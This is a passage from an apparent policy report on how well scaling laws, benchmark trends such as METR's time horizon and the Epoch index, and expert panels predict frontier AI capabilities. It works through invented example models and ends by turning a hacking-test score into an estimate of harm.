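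Developers also depart from the recommended proportions on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Chinchilla rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, and notes that some developers train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. An official who knows only a model's compute therefore can't use the formula without guessing the model's size.

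Recent work suggests that small experiments can predict the performance of larger models better than is commonly thought, but only over small increases in size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. The law worked, provided they had tuned the small models thoroughly by trying different training settings, such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one.

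When Lourie and colleagues extended their laws further, small errors grew. Laws fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed near the data but had very different values for the irreducible error, E. A forecast filed with a government would therefore be much easier to judge if the developer stated the size of its largest trial model and how many settings it had tried.

### The GPT-4 predictions

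The most striking public success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own unpublished code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI based the prediction on models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it fitted a law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups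 were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

A predicted pass rate is much closer to a capability forecast than a predicted loss is. It also shows that Altman's "fun guessing game" remark gives a misleading impression of his company's methods. But OpenAI could not estimate a pass rate for a problem that its small models never solved, so the method works only when small models sometimes succeed. A government worries most about abilities that no earlier model has had, and a developer would have few or no pass rates for those to extrapolate from.

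OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. The model has to say whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, but it is also told how the bet turned out. Larger models had done worse on the task than smaller ones, presumably because they judged the decision by its result. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better than those models. The trend was real over the range researchers had measured, so more careful curve-fitting would not have revealed the reversal.

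OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field". When it held back its largest reinforcement-learning run in August 2026, it published no such prediction.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that small models scored no better than chance on some tasks, while larger models improved sharply. They called these abilities emergent. If dangerous skills develop this way, a developer could test a dozen small models, find no sign of those skills, and still train a large model that has them.

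In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many of these jumps to how researchers had measured the abilities. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model passes only if it gets every step right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, then 90%, then 95%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 35%, then 60%. The score seems to jump even though accuracy on each step improves gradually. A test with too few questions can also make progress look sudden. A model that solves 0.1% of such tasks has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 of them, so researchers would see no progress until much later.

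*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) cites the GPT-4 predictions as evidence that large models' abilities were predictable once researchers chose suitable measures. Du and colleagues (2024) claimed that researchers can predict performance on a task, but only from models whose pretraining loss has already fallen below a certain level, because results from weaker models show no useful trend.

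Schaeffer's explanation helps a risk assessment only if the developer can measure the steps. An attacker gains little from a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step break-in and fails at the last, so the government still needs to know the probability of completing all ten. A developer that tracks accuracy on each step can forecast that probability. If it can't divide the task into steps, or if one step requires a skill that small models entirely lack, it faces the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues described. Du's claim also implies a check of whether the trial models in a filing were strong enough to score better than random guessing.

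### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies the point in the scoring process at which a model's performance stops being predictable from compute. The study checked how closely the result of each scoring step followed compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests.

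Scoring a multiple-choice test starts with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the answers each question offers, and it fell further when they recorded only whether the model picked the right one.

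For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10%, so it picks the correct one. A larger model gives the correct answer 30% but that wrong answer 35%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct answer, in line with the scaling law, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a developer would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues thought scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible.

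This mechanism applies to multiple-choice tests. It doesn't apply to a test in which a model has to break into a practice network, because that test has no fixed list of wrong answers. Results on other kinds of test can still be unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Averages over many tests follow clearer trends than individual tests do, but an average is less useful to an official who wants to know about one dangerous skill.

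Some researchers predict scores from loss instead of compute. Lourie and colleagues report good evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size, design and training settings. The relationship does not hold when the data change. This seriously limits forecasts, because developers usually improve their data between models. It also weakens OpenAI's proposal to base capability thresholds on perplexity, which depends directly on loss. Two developers' models could have the same perplexity but different skills because the developers had collected different text.

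### Learning from other developers' models

A company may have too few models of its own to fit a scaling law, and outsiders usually have none. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses public models instead. Its main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way.

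One measure of general ability, derived from the models' scores on standard tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models, and three measures together accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute than others, but the relationship between general ability and performance on harder tasks was similar for all of them.

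A developer can first estimate how much general ability its compute will produce, then use data on all developers' models to estimate what a system with that ability can do. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on tests of autonomous work. They also found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth curves, partly because nearly a hundred models leave fewer gaps in the data than four or five do.

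Their approach supports the idea that governments could make their own forecasts from a registry of many developers' models. An official could learn the second part of the forecast from the registry, but for the first part would still need to know how efficiently Model K's developer turns compute into ability. Owen (2024) had earlier fitted curves directly from compute to test scores across different companies' models, which leaves differences in the companies' efficiency as a source of error.

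Researchers often work with the log-odds of a score, which is the natural logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and 73% has log-odds of 1.0. In the registry example, models solved 30% of the programming test with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% with ten times as much. A straight line through these scores and a straight line through their log-odds both give 70% for Model K. For the next two tenfold increases in computation, however, the line through the scores gives 90% and an impossible 110%, while the line through the log-odds gives 84% and 93%.

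### A forecast for a larger run

Suppose another developer plans to train Model L with 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Model K's budget. The developer has a test of hacking skills and requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more. Its largest trial model used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 12%, or log-odds of −2.0. Smaller trials suggest that the log-odds rise by 1.0 with each tenfold increase in compute.

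Model L needs three tenfold increases, so its log-odds should be −2.0 + 3 × 1.0 = 1.0, which gives a forecast of 73%.

If the error in the developer's estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in Model L's log-odds has a standard deviation three times as large, 0.6. One standard deviation below the forecast, the log-odds are 0.4, a score of 60%. One standard deviation above, they are 1.6, a score of 83%. If the errors follow a bell curve, Model L has about a two-thirds chance of scoring between 60% and 83%. The 80% threshold corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, 0.64 standard deviations above the forecast, so Model L has a 26% chance of passing it.

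Now suppose the trial models had only been through pretraining, and post-training will add 0.7 to Model L's log-odds, which roughly doubles its odds of solving a problem. The central forecast rises to 85%, and the chance of passing the threshold rises to 70%. The developer's earlier forecast was too low because it left out post-training, even though its scaling law was correct.

A larger trial model narrows the range but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the developer also trains one with 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 50%, exactly as the law predicts. The planned model would use only ten times as much compute as this one, so the error in the log-odds shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2.

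| Largest trial model | Does the forecast include the 0.7 from post-training? | Central forecast | Range with a two-thirds chance | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No | 73% | 60–83% | 26% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | 85% | 75–91% | 70% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No | 73% | 69–77% | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | 85% | 82–87% | 94% |

With the larger trial, the developer that ignores post-training would report a 3% chance when the true figure is 94%. Its narrow range would accurately reflect the uncertainty about pretraining but greatly understate the uncertainty about the finished model. An official who saw only the range might trust this forecast more than the less misleading one from the smaller trial.

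In practice, the developer wouldn't know that post-training was worth exactly 0.7. If it expected 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and this error was independent of the error in the slope, the chance of passing the threshold with the smaller trial would be 66%. The two-thirds range would run from about 71% to 92%. This wide range is a more honest forecast than a narrow one because it includes the uncertainty about post-training.

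### What reinforcement learning adds

Leaving out post-training mattered less when OpenAI trained GPT-4. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI used to test it, the model did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the company could forecast much of its ability from pretraining alone.

Developers have since greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which models trained with similar amounts of compute differed widely because of post-training, as well as evidence that accuracy follows simple laws under controlled conditions.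 Both findings fit the Model L example, in which a law based on similar models works until the developer changes post-training.

Adding the extra operations to the compute total doesn't correct the forecast. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning in its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. If Model L's developer added 3.75% to its compute budget and used the pretraining law, the predicted log-odds would rise by less than 0.02, so the forecast would miss almost all of a gain of 0.7.

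Khatri and colleagues tried to give reinforcement learning a scaling law of its own. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, mostly to train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts in which the model solves a problem after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as training increases without limit, M is the amount of training that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B have different meanings in the Chinchilla formula.

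In the largest test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the rest. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the result at 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 2 points in the curve's ceiling. This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the later part of a stable reinforcement-learning run.

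The ceiling varied with the training method, however. In one experiment, calculating the model's final outputs more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Methods that looked best in short trials could also fall behind in long ones. Suppose two methods both start at 30% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 80% and takes 30,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads 40% to 37%, but after 100,000 it trails 57% to 68%. A forecaster who compared only the early scores would choose the wrong method for a long run. Fitting curves to the scores helps only if the trials last long enough to reveal the ceilings.

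Several limits matter for a government. The main prediction covered only a doubling of training, from the first half of a run to its end. Model K's developer could therefore make such a forecast in the summer, when its reinforcement learning is under way, but not in January. Khatri and colleagues measured success mainly on held-out problems from the collection used for training. Progress on these problems went along with progress on a separate mathematics exam, but they did not study how far it carried over to other tasks. They also tested training on mathematics and code together, but they left tasks in which a model takes many actions for future research, and those tasks include most of what an autonomous hacker would do.

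A January forecast would need a law that also works across model sizes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes a step towards one, based on training models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. It uses results from the smaller models to estimate how efficiently the largest would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the benefit levelled off, and the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model for the same compute. A developer that assumed every increase in size would bring the same benefit would have been wrong about the early part of the largest model's training.

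*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few studies of these laws exist. It used the laws it found to guide the training of an agent that reached a record 54% on Craftax, a test based on a game. This shows that scaling laws can help with planning, but the agent was not a language model and used only 10¹⁹ FLOP. Developers may have better unpublished results from their own runs, and if so, a government would learn more by asking them than by reading published papers.

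### Computing power at run time

A finished model can also do better when its user pays for more computing power, which lets it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Suppose Model L solves a hacking task in 5% of its attempts, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if the task needs a skill the model lacks, even a thousand attempts may fail. A forecast of 5% or 92% therefore means little unless the developer states how many attempts the model gets, how long it may reason and which tools it can use.

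*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this change undermines rules that rely on training compute. While larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, regulators could watch a few companies with many chips and roughly predict each advance from the size of the run. Systems that improve by reasoning for longer break that connection. The essay explains why the old forecasts might fail, but it does not measure how scores rise with computing power at run time.

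Some gains of this kind have been predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted scaling laws only to weak models, then used them to forecast how much stronger models would benefit from two existing techniques. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, it produces several answers and returns the most common one. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at much greater length, so a law fitted to these techniques in 2024 may not describe what a 2026 model gains from a larger budget.

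Model L's developer could reduce the problem by testing its trial models with several run-time budgets and fitting a separate scaling law to each budget. It might then forecast a score of 73% with one attempt and a higher score with ten. This would be more useful to officials than a single figure, because a well-funded attacker would spend more on running the model than an ordinary customer would.

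### Working backwards from a threshold

A developer can also use a scaling law in reverse, to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach a capability threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an unsigned template on the research organisation's website, recommends this for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. The template is an example draft with blanks for each company's own scores, so neither METR nor any particular developer has adopted it as policy.

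A company that used the template would choose test scores safely below those of the best models of early 2024. It would fit scaling laws to forecast how much compute its models would need to exceed these scores, and discuss the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model reached any of the scores, stricter rules would apply. Before training a leading model further, the company would then have to make a safety case, based partly on scaling laws, that the next increase would not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party would have to approve the safety case.

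For Model L, the 80% threshold is 3.39 above the trial model's log-odds of −2.0. At a slope of 1.0, reaching it takes 3.39 tenfold increases in compute, to about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than the 10²⁷ FLOP planned for Model L. A slope of 1.2 puts the threshold at 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, below the planned compute, and a slope of 0.8 puts it at 1.7 × 10²⁸. This modest uncertainty about the slope produces a 26-fold range in compute. If post-training adds 0.7 to the log-odds, the central estimate falls to about 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of the planned compute.

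The reverse forecast contains no more information than the ordinary one, but it can be easier to apply because a company controls its compute and can stop at an agreed amount. The template doesn't rely on the forecast alone. Under the stricter rules, the company would repeat its full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute counts operations and usually adjusts for more efficient methods.

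In the Model L example, a fourfold increase adds about 0.6 to the log-odds, so a model that scored 69% at its last evaluation would just reach 80% at the next. If post-training could add another 0.7 in the meantime, the developer would have to prepare its safeguards once a model scored 52%. Better post-training can also raise the score of a model whose pretraining compute hasn't changed, so the template calls for a new evaluation at least every six months, even if the developer has trained nothing larger.

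## Whether trends and expert judgement predict better

Forecasting with scaling laws requires results from a developer's own trial models, which officials rarely have. Outsiders can instead extend a trend in published test results, or ask a panel of experts what they expect. Both methods now have a public track record. Forecasters tended to expect too much progress in 2025, and several have since expected too little in 2026. These forecasts are also mostly about the best model in the field, whereas a regulator deciding what to do about Model K needs a forecast for that particular model.

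### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's, which tracks the 50% time horizon of AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model takes, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

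p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With H at 4 hours and k at 0.9, the model completes about 87% of half-hour tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 51 minutes.

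Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the recent doubling time fell to 89 days.

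### Extending the line

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d days, after t days it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d). The table uses H₀ = 4 hours and t = 270 days, roughly the time between Model K's January plan and the finished model in September.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast after 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17 hours |
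| Since 2024 | 89 days | 33 hours |

So the same published results support a forecast of either little more than one working day or about four working days. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several other measures, beginning around the time developers released the first reasoning models. It warned that the acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can't train models on them as easily.

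The starting point is uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The same relative error around a 4-hour start gives a range of 2.1 to 9.1 hours. The forecast then ranges from 5.5 hours, with the lowest start and slowest growth, to about 75 hours, with the highest start and fastest growth.

Choices in the analysis affect horizon estimates more as models improve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could justify a further cut of around 30% for the best models, though METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

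The choice of tasks also affects the result. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A forecast of 140 minutes would have been almost exactly right on the old tasks but 35% too low on the new ones, so forecasts have to name the version of the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, adds that only 14 of the original tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. It also points out that the topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even by accident, by training on similar work.

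Doublings of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

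Some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from crossing this easy stretch, but growth continued beyond it. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days. Comparing two models is only a rough check, but it gives little support for expecting a return to the seven-month rate.

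### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its January task set. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with an estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The test has too few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other lengths are estimates. If all 31 took exactly eight hours, then on the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Completing four more tasks would double the reported horizon, and a few faulty tasks or wrong time estimates could produce that difference.

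This makes forecasts hard to score. If METR can say only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, the 10-hour forecast in the table was too low. The 33-hour forecast is consistent with that result, but so is a forecast of 300 hours. Such results would never prove a forecaster who always guessed high wrong, so a government that used them to rank forecasters would favour those who guess high, whether or not they are accurate.

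METR has since changed what it measures. In September, METR (2026) based its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tests can be informative about one model without extending a trend line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gave a broader update. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

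The longer tasks should make high forecasts easier to check. They also create another break in the series, so anyone scoring a forecast from the spring will have to decide whether to use the old tasks or the new ones.

### The Epoch index and real research tasks

A single test can become too easy, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Two weak models of different ability may both score zero on a test, and two strong ones may both score close to 100%. An easier test can separate the weak models, and a harder one can separate the strong models. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, researchers can place all the tests and models on one scale of difficulty and ability.

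According to Epoch, the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Over 270 days, the two rates differ by less than two points, so they agree much more closely than METR's fast and slow trends do.

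An index score is of little use to an official, however, until it is translated into a task. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every 130 days at 14 points a year, and every 111 days at 16.4. In 270 days, a 4-hour horizon would grow to about 17 hours at the slower rate and 21 at the faster. Converting the score this way reintroduces uncertainty about the time horizon, which the index had seemed to avoid.

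Naam mainly objects that neither measure predicts how AI performs in real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He calculates that on real research tasks, models reach 80% success only on work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

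These figures need careful interpretation because Naam adjusted OpenAI's results upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the models different work as they improved. Progress inside the company was still considerable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

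How much this gap matters depends on the risk. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, which makes hacking more like METR's automatically scored tasks than like choosing a research direction. Benchmark trends may therefore be a better guide to cyber abilities than to how far AI can automate research. Forecasters should not apply either kind of trend to another skill without testing whether it holds there. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

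### What expert panels expect

An expert panel can consider factors that a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a promising new method. The largest regular exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers for probabilities, and also surveys the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests.

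Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's early answers and 1.7 million words of written reasoning. Most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a government that receives only the median cannot see how much the experts disagreed or how uncertain each one was.

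Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave of questions, which asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and development. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth, which included near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Forecasts of the 80% horizon for the end of 2026 are easier to score than forecasts of the 50% horizon because the values are lower. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart, so year-end forecasts below that were already wrong by May. Higher forecasts cannot be scored yet, but if the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would exceed 14 hours by the end of December, close to the limit of what METR's January tasks can measure.

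Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that forecasters as a group had predicted too much progress. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The reviewer thought the result should not much change the views of the group as a whole.

By early 2026, forecasts were proving too low rather than too high. The researcher Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for the year on 14 January, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". An official who had lowered every 2026 forecast to correct for the optimism of 2025 would have made these errors worse.

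The wording of a question can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early LEAP report because one question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than what they themselves thought would happen.

### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress with many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group scored its own work and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18.

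Scores for individual measures varied widely around the average. Company revenue and valuation had a combined score of about 80%, and one of the forecasters explained in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario. The score for uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. The group attributed most of this to its starting value for early 2025, which it had set too high before a METR study found that AI tools could slow experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

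The group's forecasts then changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in one quarter its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in an August update.

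By November some readers thought the AI 2027 scenario had been too slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi judged the speed-up of research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. The same month, Naam looked at real research tasks and found the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too long. Both can be right, because a company may gain a great deal from AI that does short tasks under close supervision. An overall score for the scenario therefore depends heavily on which measures the scorer includes.

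### From the field to one planned model

None of these methods was made to predict Model K. A trend in the best available model predicts how capable the frontier will be in September, but Model K may be above or below it. If its developer is usually six months behind the leaders, a 17-hour forecast for the frontier, with a doubling time of 131 days, becomes about 6.5 hours for Model K. An official can make that correction from public results, but it assumes that the developer will stay six months behind. The EU exercise in aggregate forecasting would also describe the industry as a whole rather than a particular developer's model.

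Outsiders have to guess some of what a developer knows about its own models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered three explanations for why Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on programming tasks. It might have been a fluke. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. Or AI might have begun to speed up the research. Because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, Todd inferred that it might be about five times as large, whereas Anthropic knew its size before training began.

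Todd also predicted that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. That was a little over half a doubling above Naam's figure of 4 hours, a fairly small error for this measure. But Todd had already seen the model's results on other tests, and such results aren't available in January for a model that doesn't exist yet.

A developer's private knowledge should therefore help most when a model will depart from the trend. That knowledge includes the developer's plans and trial results, and may include finished models that the public can't use. It is hard to tell how much this knowledge improves a forecast, and the closest thing to a measurement is about existing models.

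For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

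Changing the multiple of the earlier rate from 1.7 to 1.9 makes little difference to a forecast of the whole field. If the earlier rate was 8 index points a year, the higher multiple would add about 1.2 points more than the lower one over 270 days. By Naam's rule of thumb, those extra points would lengthen the 80% time horizon by about 18%. By comparison, the choice between METR's fast and slow trends changes the forecast by a factor of three.

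The private data may have mattered more for deciding which trend to believe. Thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models made that much harder to argue. By thezvi's account, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* likewise says that the report changed some experts' minds about how soon AI might improve itself. The outcomes that could show whether their new views are more accurate are still to come.

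Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration, which affects whether a forecaster should assume it will continue. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Readers can't easily judge which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

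Anthropic also gave METR its forecasts of future models' results. Comparing such forecasts with outsiders' forecasts would directly measure what private knowledge adds, but no published study appears to do this for planned models. Such a study would need a trend forecast, a panel's median forecast and the developer's own forecast of the same test score, all dated before training. If the trend forecast for Model K was a 17-hour horizon, the developer's was 10 hours and the result was 12, the trend forecast would be off by half a doubling and the developer's by about a quarter. With only one model, that difference could be luck, so the study would have to cover many models, including some that departed sharply from the trend.

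## Whether a government can act on a prediction

Even with an accurate forecast of a model's hacking score, government officials have to estimate how much damage the model could do and compare that with the cost of each possible response. Regulators of chemicals, pathogen research and large building projects have long made such decisions, often using predictions that turned out to be wrong.

### From a score to a risk

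The developer of Model L, the larger of the two invented models, requires stronger safeguards if the model scores at least 80% on a test of hacking skills. A model with a high score causes harm only if someone gets hold of it, wants to attack, chooses a target where the model's skills help, and gets past the target's defences.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes how researchers have begun to estimate the risk of harm from a model. They start with uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it, then combine it with the number of potential attackers, how likely those attackers are to pursue harmful goals, and their chance of success in real conditions.

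An official might estimate the harm from Model L as follows. Forty criminal groups could obtain and use the model, and a quarter of them would attempt a major attack within a year, making ten attempts. The model would raise the success rate of such attempts from 5% to 15%, adding one successful attack a year. If each successful attack costs its victims $500 million, the extra loss is $500 million a year.

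Existing defences can greatly change this figure. If companies first used similar models to find and fix flaws in their own software, the success rate might rise only to 8%. The extra loss would then be $150 million, although Model L's score would be the same.

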